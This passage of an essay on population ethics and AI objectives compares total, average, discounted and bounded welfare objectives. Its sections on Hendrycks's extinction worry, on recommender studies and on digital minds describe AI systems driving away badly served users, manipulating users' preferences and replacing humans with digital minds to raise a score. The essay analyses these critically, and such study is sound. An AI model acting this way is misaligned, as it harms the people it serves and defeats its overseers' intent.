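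An egalitarian could reject the central premise. In the first state, option 1 leaves Ann and Bob equal at 1, while option 2 gives Bob 9 and Ann 1. Gustafsson and colleagues acknowledge that someone might accept worse chances for Bob to avoid that inequality. Presentists would reject the premise that it does not matter who has which welfare level, because they care whether a person already exists. Other defenders of person-affecting views would deny that society can rank every pair of outcomes. Gustafsson and colleagues reply that incomplete rankings usually lead to inconsistent choices over time, and that policy analysis routinely compares different populations.

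*Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2020) starts from a single ranking of how good different prospects are for a person. It adds three weak axioms about impartiality and respect for what is good for individuals. Where the population varies, it also adds a mild condition on how the individual ranking treats non-existence. Under these assumptions, the individual ranking determines exactly one ranking for society. Neither ranking has to follow expected utility theory, and some lives may be incomparable with one another or with non-existence.

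If the ranking for individuals follows expected utility theory, society must rank prospects by their expected total utility. The most important condition is independence, which means that if one prospect is better for a person than another, it is still better after each is mixed with the same chance of some third prospect. McCarthy and colleagues show that, given their axioms, independence for individuals is essentially equivalent to a strong form of separability for society. A designer who accepts independence for one person's gambles therefore has a reason to accept that unaffected people should not influence decisions about others.

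None of these theorems determines the critical level. The conclusions of the first two papers include a level c, and Gustafsson and colleagues also allow a function that gives more weight to people who are worse off. In the framework of McCarthy and colleagues, the value of a new life depends on how that life compares with non-existence in the ranking for individuals. Deriving the total view requires a further assumption, such as that the world never becomes worse when someone is added whose life is good for them and nobody else is affected. A positive c violates this assumption for lives with welfare between 0 and c. Someone who finds the Repugnant Conclusion unacceptable can reject the assumption and keep a positive c without contradicting any of the theorems.

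### What a powerful AI would do with a sum

Total welfare depends on how much welfare there is, not on who has it. Suppose an AI that maximizes total welfare controls a million units of energy. A human life takes 100 units and has a welfare of 80, while a digital mind takes 1 unit and has a welfare of 10. If the AI spends all the energy on humans, 10,000 people live and the total is 800,000. If it spends everything on digital minds, the total is 10 million. It has no reason to keep a mixture, because replacing one human with a hundred digital minds uses the same energy and adds 920 to the total. Subtracting a critical level from the welfare of each life would reverse the result only if that level were above about 9.3.

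The AI must also choose how much energy to give each life. Suppose a life that uses r units of energy has a welfare of √r − 1, so each extra unit helps less than the last. A life that uses 100 units has a welfare of 9, and one that uses four units has a welfare of 1. With 10,000 units, the AI could create 100 people of the first kind, for a total of 900, or 2,500 of the second, for a total of 2,500. Four units per life gives the highest possible total, so the AI would create the large population with low welfare that the Repugnant Conclusion describes. If each extra unit helped as much as the last, the AI might instead prefer a few enormous minds. Both examples assume that the objective sets no upper limit on total value.

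Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how large such a sum could become. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion biological humans, there would be room for 10²³ people at a time. But if a civilisation used each star's energy to run 10⁴² computer operations per second, and simulating a human mind took 10¹⁷ operations per second, it could simulate 10³⁸ people at a time. The simulated population is a million billion times larger, so an AI that maximised total welfare would prefer it even if each simulated life were far less good than a human one. Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in colonisation loses about 10²⁹ potential lives, or more than 10¹³ if only biological humans count.

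Bostrom concluded from this that utilitarians should make reducing existential risk their overriding priority, ahead of developing technology faster. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people can realistically change the date of colonisation by years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, one percentage point of it is ten million years. Bostrom therefore wrote that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying colonisation by more than ten million years. The same conclusion follows from any view, utilitarian or not, that adds up enough of what is valuable across people without heavily discounting the future.

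Person-affecting utilitarians reach a different conclusion, because a delay of ten million years would save nobody now alive. For them, extinction is bad because it cuts short existing lives, by about 40 years each on Bostrom's estimate. If nobody alive today will live long enough to benefit from space colonisation, preventing extinction is very important but comparable to fighting poverty or disease. If some people might live that long, they could gain enormously, and even a 1% chance of that could outweigh everything else. To benefit, they would need humanity to survive and advanced medicine to arrive before they died, so Bostrom concluded that a person-affecting utilitarian must balance safety against speed.

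"Safety" has an unusual meaning in the argument from the total view, because Bostrom defines an existential risk as a threat to "Earth-originating intelligent life" or its potential. If AIs replaced humans and filled the galaxies with good lives, that would not be an existential catastrophe in his sense. Whether the total view favours protecting humans from AI therefore depends partly on whether the AIs would have welfare and whether they would create more of it.

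### Hendrycks's charge and the replies

In *Suicidal Compassion*, published in AI Frontiers in September 2026, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that many people who shape AI at the leading companies hold or lean towards total utilitarianism, and that this could lead them to risk human extinction. Utilitarians count all sentient beings impartially. If AIs became sentient and could experience more pleasure per watt than humans, giving them the resources that humans now use would produce the greatest total welfare.

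Hendrycks considers a compromise that Carl Shulman and Bostrom discuss in a paper on digital minds, in which AIs with a great capacity for welfare receive 99.99% of resources and humans receive the other 0.01%. He thinks this still shows utilitarians' priorities, and that they would almost certainly choose AIs over humans if they could not have both. But a strict maximiser of total welfare would not give humans even 0.01% if AIs could produce more welfare with it. Someone who accepts the compromise because humans have a claim to survive is therefore not just maximising total welfare.

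His more practical worry is about risk. He imagines the public voting to keep humans in control of society, and utilitarians in AI companies regarding this as a permanent loss of future AI welfare. They might then release AIs capable of taking control, accepting some chance of extinction even though they don't want it. The total view allows such a trade. If human control would limit the future to a thousandth of its potential value, a gamble with a 1% chance of achieving the full value would have ten times the expected total.

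The evidence that company staff would take the gamble is weaker. The AI Frontiers essay relies heavily on their ties to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good and that Hendrycks calls utilitarian-aligned. These ties do not show that a person accepts the total view, let alone its most extreme implications. Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse human extinction.

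Hendrycks also cites the researcher Andrew Critch, who thinks roughly one in ten people working in AI would accept human extinction because they expect AI to be morally better than humans. This is one person's estimate, and people may hold that belief for reasons other than adding up welfare. Critch estimates that another 5% believe AI will be fitter to survive. Hendrycks associates this second view with accelerationists, who want more intelligence or complexity in the universe, whether or not it increases welfare.

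Some prominent people have spoken in favour of AI succeeding humanity. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that the Google cofounder Larry Page dismissed efforts to prevent AI-driven extinction as "speciesist", and that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said that "we should not resist succession". The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity as the next step in evolution (testimony on openparliament.ca). These remarks show that the belief exists, but not that the people who hold it are maximising total welfare.

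Readers of an effective altruism forum debated the essay in a thread called *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*. One pointed out that the movement is almost obsessively concerned about human extinction, and that a utilitarian can favour human survival for several reasons: AIs may have no welfare, their lives may be bad, or they may fail to create a flourishing future. These are good reasons at present, but they depend on facts about AI. If researchers became confident that AIs were happy and would remain so, a total utilitarian would have to find other reasons for keeping humans in control.

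The same reader objected that Hendrycks rejects impartiality merely because he dislikes its implications. Slave owners would have disliked them too. The comparison shows that an unwelcome conclusion cannot by itself refute a moral principle. But slavery harmed people who existed, whereas much of the supposed gain from replacing humans would go to beings who would otherwise never exist. A person can be impartial among everyone who exists and still deny that creating more happy beings justifies killing people.

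Hendrycks proposes an alternative, Eigenism, which weights concern for others by how closely connected they are to the person choosing. Another commenter worried that this could justify favouring one's own sex or race, and noted that the paper on Eigenism appears to give a family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined. A view that counts closeness may protect humans from replacement by AIs, but could also give very little protection to people in the distant future, with whom nobody alive has a close connection.

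Another reply was that a misaligned superintelligence would not maximise anyone's welfare, so even someone who wanted AI successors should solve the alignment problem first. A commenter answered that an AI told to maximise its own wellbeing might do so very well and still wipe out humans. The misalignment argument works against replacing humans with an arbitrary AI, but it does not address Hendrycks's concern about AIs that successfully pursue total welfare.

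Hendrycks's evidence concerns what staff believe, and he cites no company document or training objective that instructs an AI to maximise total welfare. A utilitarian employee may work on a system that follows its users' requests, and a programmer with no interest in moral philosophy may write code that adds up everyone's welfare. Staff could still bring their beliefs into a system through the training examples they choose, the principles they write for it, or their decisions about how much power to give it. Showing that they did would require evidence about those choices, beyond evidence of personal and professional ties.

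## Objectives averaged over the people served

Many measures of success are averages rather than totals. A machine learning model usually learns by minimising its average loss, a penalty for errors, over its training examples. Companies track average user satisfaction, and hospitals track the share of patients who survive. When a system can affect whom it serves, however, optimising an average can reward it for removing people with below-average results.

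### Why averages are common

Totals are hard to compare between groups of different sizes. A hospital that treats twice as many patients may have more deaths even if its care is better. An average removes the effect of size, which makes it useful for judging the quality of a service. But when a system's objective is an average, serving more people equally well does not raise its score. A system with two hundred users scores the same as one with a hundred if the mix of good and bad experiences is the same.

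Harsanyi gave a philosophical argument for averages that imagines an impartial observer who knows how well off everyone in a society is but has an equal chance of turning out to be any of them. Suppose 60 of a society's 100 people have welfare 8 and 40 have welfare 3. The observer's expected welfare is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6, which is also the average. An observer who maximises expected welfare will therefore choose the society with the highest average. *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) traces the argument to Harsanyi's first publication, in 1953, and distinguishes it from his aggregation theorem.

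If the population is fixed, this supports the total view just as well. Harsanyi accepted the average view when the population can vary, as shown in an exchange of letters with Ng that Ng included in an appendix to a 1983 paper.

The two views can be seen as disagreeing about whether the observer is sure to exist. An observer who is sure to be someone in the society expects 8 in SMALL and 5.67 in LARGE, and so prefers SMALL. If the observer is instead equally likely to be any of the thirty people in LARGE, only ten of whom exist in SMALL, and never existing counts as 0, then SMALL is worth only 8 × 10/30, or 2.67, while LARGE is still worth 5.67. This observer divides every total by the same number, thirty, and so ranks the societies by their totals, as the total view does.

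Neither assumption is obviously right. Guaranteeing that the observer will exist seems odd when the choice is about who will exist. But an observer who may never exist has to put a value on non-existence, which again raises the problem of where to set the zero point.

### Raising an average without serving anyone better

Suppose the 100 people are users of an AI service, and their welfare scores measure how much they benefit from it. If the 40 badly served users leave, the average rises from 6 to 8 even though nobody is better served than before, and the total falls from 600 to 480.

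When a person with welfare w leaves a group of N people with average Q, the average rises by

(Q − w)/(N − 1)

Keeping that person and improving the service until they reached the old average would raise the score by (Q − w)/N, which is slightly less than the gain from losing them. Losing a badly served user therefore helps the score at least as much as bringing that user up to average, and is probably much easier.

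Besides driving people out, a system can raise the average by admitting only people who are easy to please, as a surgeon could raise a survival rate by refusing to operate on the sickest patients. It can also change people, or create new ones, so that they are easy to please. The table applies each method to the same 100 users.

| Change | Users | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6 | 600 |
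| The 40 badly served users leave | 60 | 8 | 480 |
| Fifty people apply, and the service admits all of them (10 at welfare 9, 40 at 5) | 150 | 5.93 | 890 |
| The service admits only the 10 at welfare 9 | 110 | 6.27 | 690 |
| The 40 come to rate the same service at 8 | 100 | 8 | 800 |
| Someone creates 100 new users at 10 | 200 | 8 | 1,600 |

An AI that maximised the total would have no reason to drive out or turn away anyone with a positive score. But it would gain from making people easier to please, and even more from creating them.

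### Badly served users who leave

In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues studied what happens when users leave a service that works badly for them and the company retrains its model on those who remain. In one example, a model outputs a single number for all its users. Half of them want −1 and half want 1, and each user's loss is the squared distance between the model's number and the one they want. The fair choice is 0, which gives everyone a loss of 1.

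This balance does not last. If a few more users from one group stay, the number with the lowest average loss moves towards that group. The other group's losses rise, more of its members leave, and the next model serves them even worse. Under the retention rule that Hashimoto and colleagues assume, any small imbalance eventually grows in this way. If one group left entirely, the average loss would fall from 1 to 0, even though the model had lost half of its users.

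They also simulated a classification task with two groups, each of which gained 1,000 new users every round. Users left in proportion to the model's errors. The model's accuracy was high and similar for both groups at first, but after 500 rounds the model had almost no data from one group and poor accuracy for it.

In a further experiment with real people, Hashimoto and colleagues built autocomplete systems from tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, varying the share of each. Online workers used the systems to retype ten tweets from one of the two dialects, then rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using such a system. The 1,000 responses supplied the satisfaction and retention rates for a simulation of later rounds.

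The study compared ordinary training with a method that gives extra weight to the examples with the highest losses, without requiring group labels. For the minority dialect, this method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 70% to 85%, with only a slight decline for the majority.

These results are good evidence that training on averages can serve a minority worse and make it more likely to leave. They are weaker evidence about how fast real groups would shrink, because the workers only said what they would do and were retyping other people's tweets. The results also cover only how the minority was treated, not whether the overall average rose as people left. No model was trained to drive users away, since each was fitted to the users who remained.

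### Systems that learn to change their users

A system that can influence who uses it in the future may learn to do so because this improves its score. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender scored on how well it predicts which articles people will click. It can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its audience. If some types of user are easier to predict than others, the score rises when the less predictable ones leave. For example, a news service that publishes inflammatory articles may attract people with extreme views and drive away moderates, and its recommender may then appear to perform better.

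Whether a system acts on this incentive depends partly on its training method. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news recommender. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and their loyalty to the service rose or fell depending on how much the top article interested them. They compared ordinary training with population-based training, which trains several recommenders in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth.

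Over 20 trials, population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users more quickly. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those with population-based training had changed their users more than equally accurate ones without it. The experiment shows that a new training method can make the problem worse even if the objective stays the same, but not how strong the effect would be in a real service, because the simulation made some change inevitable. Typically, only one type of user remained after a few hundred steps.

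Losing a difficult user usually raises a system's later scores, so a developer might try to remove the incentive to drive such users away by making the system optimize only its immediate score. Krueger and colleagues tested this approach with agents that could give up half a point now to gain a full point on the next step. The agents were supposed to ignore the next step and refuse. They almost always refused with ordinary training, but often accepted the trade with population-based training. Q-learning, another common method, led to the same failure in three of five runs without population-based training.

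Moving agents between copies of the environment largely solved the problem in these tests, because an agent's sacrifice then benefited the next agent. It did not work well in the news simulation.

Changing what people want can raise a score even if no one leaves. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who does not want an AI to show him conspiracy theories. The AI loses 100 points for showing him one, but doing so turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who then gives it 100 points for each one. If the AI adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step, influencing him produces a net gain by the third step.

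Bob's case resembles a choice between populations. Bob the sceptic and Bob the believer are like two possible people, and the AI's action determines which of them will exist to judge it. An AI that counts only how satisfied the resulting Bob is has a reason to produce whichever Bob is easier to satisfy.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI should follow, and found problems with all of them. Using people's final preferences gives the AI even more reason to manipulate them. Using their initial preferences can hold them to views they would otherwise have outgrown. A more cautious rule permits a course of action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets that condition. These theoretical examples show why asking users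 whether they are satisfied may not reveal a problem, but they do not show how often real systems manipulate people.

### Does the average view favour killing the unhappy?

Parfit objected that averaging only over survivors favours killing everyone but the happiest. With 60 people at 8 and 40 at 3, killing the 40 would raise the average from 6 to 8. One reply is to average over everyone who ever lives. If 8 and 3 are lifetime welfare, and the 40 are killed painlessly halfway through their lives with 1.5 each, the average falls from 6 to 5.4. Harsanyi's observer would also oppose the killing, since they would have a 40% chance of being one of the people killed.

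This reply works for people who already exist, at least in cases like this one, but not for people who could still be prevented from existing. If the 40 had not yet been born, preventing their births would raise the average over all lives from 6 to 8, even though all 40 lives would have been worth living.

The reply also requires the average to cover whole lives. Suppose an AI system for a health service maximised the average welfare of the people alive in each year. Someone living at a positive but below-average level would lower that average, so it would rise if that person died sooner. The philosopher Kalle Grill rejects averages with this implication. He proposes grouping people by when they are born, averaging lifetime welfare within each group and adding up the averages.

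*Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023) shows that Grill's method can favour a change that makes everyone worse off. In its example, the same three people exist in both outcomes, but one is born later in outcome B.

| | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Born in the first period | 21 and 31 (average 26) | 30 (average 30) |
| Born in the second period | 11 (average 11) | 10 and 20 (average 15) |
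| Sum of the averages | 37 | 45 |

Each person has one point less in outcome B, but both averages rise because the person in the middle moves from a group where they were below average to one where they are above it. The comedian Will Rogers joked that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states. A company that added up average satisfaction across regions or subscription plans could improve its score the same way, by moving users between groups.

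Grouping people by date of birth also does not stop strangers from affecting the value of a new life. Tarsney and colleagues imagine a woman in ancient Mesoamerica deciding whether to have a child. Under Grill's method, the answer could depend on the welfare of Egyptians born at about the same time, whom she could never have heard of.

### Sums and votes can be rigged too

An objective that sums satisfied preferences rewards creating the easily satisfied digital minds that Moret warned about. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suggest that designers could build a digital mind whose only desire is that a particular red button be pressed at least once. Some philosophers would exclude such a preference as unreasonable. Shulman and Bostrom reply that digital minds could also want love, knowledge and achievement, and that close equivalents of these would be easy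 to provide in virtual reality.

Voting is vulnerable for a similar reason. Suppose 60 voters support one policy and 40 support another. If one of the 40 is a digital mind that makes 30 copies of itself, and they vote as it does, the minority wins by 70 votes to 60. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a mind might have to share its voting power with its copies. The original and its 30 copies would then have one vote between them, and the result would remain 60 to 40. This prevents a mind from gaining votes by copying itself, but the copies then add no voting power, however many there are or however much the decision affects them.

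Shulman and Bostrom also suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to protect humans' rights. Humans would then be safer even if digital minds greatly outnumbered them. But this would also create voters with convenient preferences, and Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it would be wrong to engineer minds so precisely that they were sure to consent.

Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, considers how people might alter a society to influence an AI that follows the society's values. He imagines that one country builds a powerful AI and gives standing to everyone alive, so that the AI counts all their values. A second country, which has spent its money on weapons, kills everyone in the first, and the AI then follows the values of the killers. The rule of counting everyone alive gives no reason to object, because the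 dead no longer have standing.

Few AI systems combine a whole society's values today, so Baum's evidence comes from human politics. The Ku Klux Klan used violence to keep Black Americans from voting. Many countries have forcibly sterilised people to limit the size of particular groups, and Israel's fertility policy has aimed partly to maintain a Jewish majority. These cases show that governments and political movements have tried to change who votes and who is born, but they don't show that anyone would do the same to influence an AI.

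Baum argues that Indigenous peoples tend to give more weight to future generations and to nonhumans than other populations do, and that there would be many more Indigenous people today if not for genocide. An AI that aggregated the values of everyone now alive might therefore give future generations less weight than it would have if those killings had not happened.

Changing a society's values is not always wrong. Baum's examples of good influence include teaching ethics and campaigning for women's right to vote. He concludes that designers need a separate ethical standard to tell good influence from bad, because they cannot derive it from the values that people are trying to influence.

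### What the remedies bring back

A developer can prevent some of these problems by changing whom the objective counts. The table compares five objectives for the service with 100 users. It assumes that people who leave get 0 from the service, and that any newcomers have welfare 5 and do not affect existing users.

| Objective | Now | After the 40 leave | After 20 newcomers join instead |
|---|---|---|---|
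| Average over current users | 6 | 8 | 5.83 |
| Average over the original 100 | 6 | 4.8 | 6 |
| Average over everyone who has ever used the service | 6 | 4.8 | 5.83 |
| Total over current users | 600 | 480 | 700 |
| Welfare of the worst-served current user | 3 | 8 | 3 |

Always averaging over the original 100 users removes the incentive to drive any of them out or to select newcomers. Mennen recommended a fixed population for a superintelligence partly for this reason. But the average then excludes the newcomers, so how the service treats them has no effect on it. If the fixed population is everyone alive now and the objective measures their welfare, the result is presentism.

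Counting everyone who has ever used the service also penalises driving people out. It corresponds to the average view over all lives, so it still favours turning away anyone who would lower the average. The developer could prevent this by also counting everyone the service might have admitted and giving those it turned away a score of 0. Every total would then be divided by the same number, as it is for the observer who could be any of thirty possible people, and the ranking would match the total view's.

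These remedies also depend on the score the developer gives people who are absent. If the developer kept counting the 40 at their last score of 3, the average over everyone who had ever used the service would stay at 6 after they left. A score of 0 may be too low for someone who has found a better service. When an AI affects who lives and dies, people may be absent because they died or were never born, and the developer has to decide how to count a shortened life or a life never lived.

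A rule that focuses on the worst-served user protects the worst off in a fixed population, but it can reward their removal when the population can change. Hashimoto and colleagues relate their method to the philosopher John Rawls's principle of giving priority to the worst off. The method makes badly served people less likely to leave, because it serves them better. If they leave anyway, though, the lowest score among current users rises from 3 to 8.

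None of the five objectives prevents an AI from making people easier to please. If the 40 came to rate the same poor service at 8, all five scores would rise. A developer could respond by measuring people's experiences instead of their satisfied preferences. Baum suggests an AI that mainly maximises total experienced welfare and follows society's values wherever doing so does not greatly reduce that total. Rigging a vote would then achieve less, but the developer would have adopted the total view for the decisions that matter most. Baum adds that this objective could also be manipulated, by changing how much sentient beings can experience.

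## Discounting and bounded utility

Discounting and bounded utility affect how much new people count in an objective, even after a designer has decided whose welfare to add up and what level of welfare counts as zero. A discount gives less weight to later events, including the lives of people born later. A bound caps total value, so that beyond some point more good lives make almost no difference. Designers usually adopt them for reasons unrelated to population.

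### The discount factor in reinforcement learning

Researchers call the sum of a reinforcement learning agent's future rewards its return. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual discounted form:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the reward at the next step, R₂ is the reward at the step after that, and γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. If γ is below 1, a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), called the effective horizon, which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) explains that, by this rule of thumb, an agent with a factor of 0.99 takes about 100 future steps into account. With this factor, steps beyond the horizon still carry about 37% of the total weight, though a reward 1,000 steps away counts for only about 1/23,000 of its full value.

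The main reason for discounting is that a task without an end can have an infinite sum of rewards, and an agent can't rank two plans if both sums are infinite. If rewards are bounded and the discount factor γ is below 1, the sum is finite. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) adds that rewards become less certain the longer the agent has to wait for them.

Discounting also makes learning more stable. Many algorithms start with a rough estimate of how good each situation is, then repeatedly correct it using the estimates for the situations that follow. In the ideal case, each round multiplies the largest error by γ or less. After ten rounds, the largest error is at most about 35% of its original size if γ is 0.9, but it could still be about 90% if γ is 0.99. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*,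 note that most algorithms of this kind become increasingly unstable as γ approaches 1. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) describes a related problem, in which estimation errors accumulate over long horizons.

Language models are mostly an exception. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers commonly set γ to 1 because each response has a finite length. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses a factor below 1 to encourage shorter answers. Even with a factor of 1, this training doesn't necessarily treat all generations equally, because the episode ends when the response does, and later events count only if the grading takes them into account.

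### How a discount weights later people

Suppose the twenty new people in LARGE are born some time from now, and the objective multiplies their welfare by a weight d while counting the ten existing people in full. SMALL still scores 80, and LARGE scores 70 + 100d, so LARGE ranks higher only if d is above 0.1.

At a yearly discount rate r, the weight after t years is e^(−rt), so LARGE ranks higher only if r is below ln(10)/t. The rate must be below about 7.7% if the new people live 30 years from now, 2.3% if they live 100 years from now, and 0.23% if they live 1,000 years from now, even though their lives are equally good in all three cases.

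The ranking also depends on the length of a time step. With a discount factor of 0.99 and steps of one year, people living in 30 years' time have a weight of 0.74, and LARGE wins 144 to 80. With the same factor and steps of one month, their weight is only 0.027, and SMALL wins 80 to about 73. A designer who copies a discount factor from another project may therefore reverse the ranking without noticing. Engineers can avoid this by adjusting γ to keep the horizon fixed in real time, as *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* does.

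Small changes in γ also have large effects. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 makes an endless stream of equal rewards over 10% more valuable. The same change multiplies the weight of someone living 1,000 steps in the future by about 2.7.

Discounting can also lead an agent to put off a worthwhile sacrifice forever. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) warns that a robot may do better on its discounted objective by endlessly repeating a cycle with small losses than by accepting the loss needed to reach its goal. The same could happen with a harm to future generations. Suppose a repair causes a single loss of 30 and would end a harm that causes a loss of 1 every year. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, the harm's total discounted loss is only 10, so the AI leaves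 it alone. The calculation is the same every year, so the AI never makes the repair. With a factor of 0.99, the total is 100 and the AI makes the repair at once.

A discounted sum is also a dictatorship of the present, in Chichilnisky's sense, if each generation's welfare has fixed upper and lower limits. Changes far enough in the future are then discounted too heavily to reverse a ranking.

### Time preference and the chance of extinction

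Pure time preference means giving people's welfare less weight merely because it comes later. In 1928 the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called this ethically indefensible. *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, 2018) distinguishes pure time preference from two other reasons for discounting that are easily confused with it.

One of these reasons applies to goods. Economists often write the discount rate for consumption as

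r = ρ + θg

where ρ is the rate of pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The term θg gives less weight to an extra dollar in the future because the person receiving it will probably be richer. Arrow thought this fairly uncontroversial. But it is not a reason to discount welfare, so a designer whose rewards already measure welfare should leave it out.

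The other reason is that later generations may never exist. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, it has about a 90% chance of surviving another century and a 37% chance of surviving another thousand years. An objective that maximises expected total welfare multiplies each generation's welfare by the probability that the generation will exist. Chichilnisky and colleagues call this the extinction discounting rule, and report that the Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change, also favoured it. Under this rule, everyone who exists counts equally. Extinction risk alone would reduce the weight of people living a century from now to 0.1 only if humanity had a 90% chance of dying out before then.

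A discount for extinction risk and a pure time preference can have the same formula, since a designer can set γ equal to the yearly chance of survival. But an AI may be able to change that chance. Cutting the yearly risk of extinction from 0.1% to 0.05% doubles humanity's expected future from 1,000 years to 2,000. If the objective also has a pure time preference of 1% a year, the discounted future grows only from about 91 years to 95. If the designer instead fixes γ at 0.999 and the objective doesn't account for extinction separately, the AI gains nothing by making extinction less likely.

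The best argument for pure time preference, from the economist Tjalling Koopmans, is about logical consistency. If humanity continues forever, a future where every generation has a total welfare of 8 is clearly better than one where every generation has 5, but both undiscounted sums are infinite. Koopmans argued that no satisfactory ranking of all such endless futures can treat generations equally, and Arrow accepted this, perhaps reluctantly. Chichilnisky and colleagues suspect that Koopmans meant the argument to apply only to one consumer's preferences over time, not to choices made on behalf of society.

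They reply that humanity will eventually die out, so the ranking does not need to cover every endless future. If the expected number of people who will ever live is finite, and each person's utility has an upper and lower limit, expected total utility gives a coherent ranking without any pure time preference. The population assumption is plausible but not trivial, since the chance of extinction must grow fast enough to outweigh any growth in population. Discounting needs a similar assumption. If welfare per person stays the same but the population grows by 2% a year, total welfare is still infinite when discounted at 1%.

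Arrow also attributed a weaker argument to Koopmans, that without discounting, the present generation would have to sacrifice too much for later ones. This may be a good reason to limit how much an AI can demand of people alive now. A designer could set such a limit directly, without making the welfare of someone born in a thousand years count for less.

### Average reward and variable discount factors

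For tasks that never end, Naik and colleagues instead recommend maximising the long-run average reward per step. They argue that the score shouldn't depend heavily on an agent's early steps, because the agent may never return to the situations it started in. A long-run average gives no weight to any finite opening period.

Maximizing long-run average welfare treats future generations in the opposite extreme way from discounting. Suppose total welfare could be 80 every year forever, or 0 for the first hundred years and 81 every year after that. The AI would choose the second plan because its long-run average is higher, even though everyone now alive would lose everything. Chichilnisky's conditions also rule out this "dictatorship of the future".

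Averaging reward over time does not settle whether each step's reward should be total or average welfare. Also, if the yearly risk of extinction can never fall below some positive level, humanity will almost certainly die out eventually, and every later step will have a reward of 0. The long-run average is then 0 whatever the AI does, so the objective gives a future that lasts a thousand years the same value as one that lasts a billion.

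Pitis asks whether a rational agent needs a fixed discount factor in the first place. He starts with seven axioms. Four are standard conditions for expected utility, and the other three are:

- Actions that could never actually happen make no difference to the ranking.
- An agent's preferences between plans stay the same before and after it takes its next action.
- If two plans agree for the first n steps, the difference in value between them vanishes as n grows.

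These axioms imply that utility is a reward plus the discounted utility of what follows, but the discount factor can vary with the situation and the action. It can even exceed 1 at some steps, provided that the overall effect in the long run is still to discount.

To show why a fixed discount factor is too restrictive, Pitis imagines an agent that walks forever along one of three paths on the side of a cliff and can jump down but never climb back up. He assigns plausible utilities to walking along each path and to several plans that involve jumping. No fixed discount factor can reproduce all of these utilities. With γ at 0.9, a reward function that fits the other plans gives the low path a utility of −30 instead of the intended 100, and the middle path −20 instead of 0.

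A designer who accepts Pitis's axioms could therefore discount delays in delivering goods without discounting people born later, at least for many generations. But the last axiom makes the sufficiently distant future count for almost nothing. Pitis describes it as a mild form of impatience that makes outcomes in finite time meaningful when the horizon is infinite. Someone who agrees with Ramsey would probably reject it as an ethical principle, even if it is useful for an agent learning a task.

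### Where the ceiling goes

A bounded utility function has an upper limit, however good the outcome. Its effect on population depends on whether the limit applies to each person or to the whole outcome.

If each person's utility is capped at 10, the total for N people can still reach 10N, which grows without limit as N increases. This cap leaves the scores of SMALL and LARGE at 80 and 170. Because Chichilnisky and colleagues use this kind of cap, they also need the expected population to be finite.

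A ceiling on the value of the whole outcome works differently. Let W be total welfare, and let social value be

V = 1 − e^(−W/50)

V rises whenever W rises but never reaches 1. SMALL has a value of 0.80 and LARGE has 0.97, so LARGE still ranks higher. When outcomes are certain, any function that always rises with the total ranks them exactly as the total view does. The outcomes in the addition, replacement and ending tests are certain, so those tests would not reveal the ceiling.

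Gambles do reveal it. Suppose an AI can have SMALL for certain or take a gamble that yields LARGE with probability p and nobody otherwise, which has value 0. The gamble is better if p is greater than the value of SMALL divided by the value of LARGE.

| Social value | SMALL | LARGE | Lowest acceptable chance of LARGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| W (no ceiling) | 80 | 170 | 47% |
| 1 − e^(−W/500) | 0.15 | 0.29 | 51% |
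| 1 − e^(−W/50) | 0.80 | 0.97 | 83% |
| 1 − e^(−W/10) | 0.9997 | Almost 1 | 99.97% |

All four objectives agree when outcomes are certain, but one accepts a 53% chance of an empty world and another rejects a one-in-a-thousand chance. This difference comes entirely from a scale that the designer has to choose.

The variable value views in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* instead put the ceiling on how much population size contributes to value. In the simplest version, value is average welfare multiplied by a function of population size, N, that rises towards a limit. This ceiling can also change the ranking of outcomes that involve no risk. If the function is 1 − e^(−N/5), SMALL scores 6.9 and LARGE scores 5.7, because ten people already bring the function close to its limit and LARGE has the lower average.

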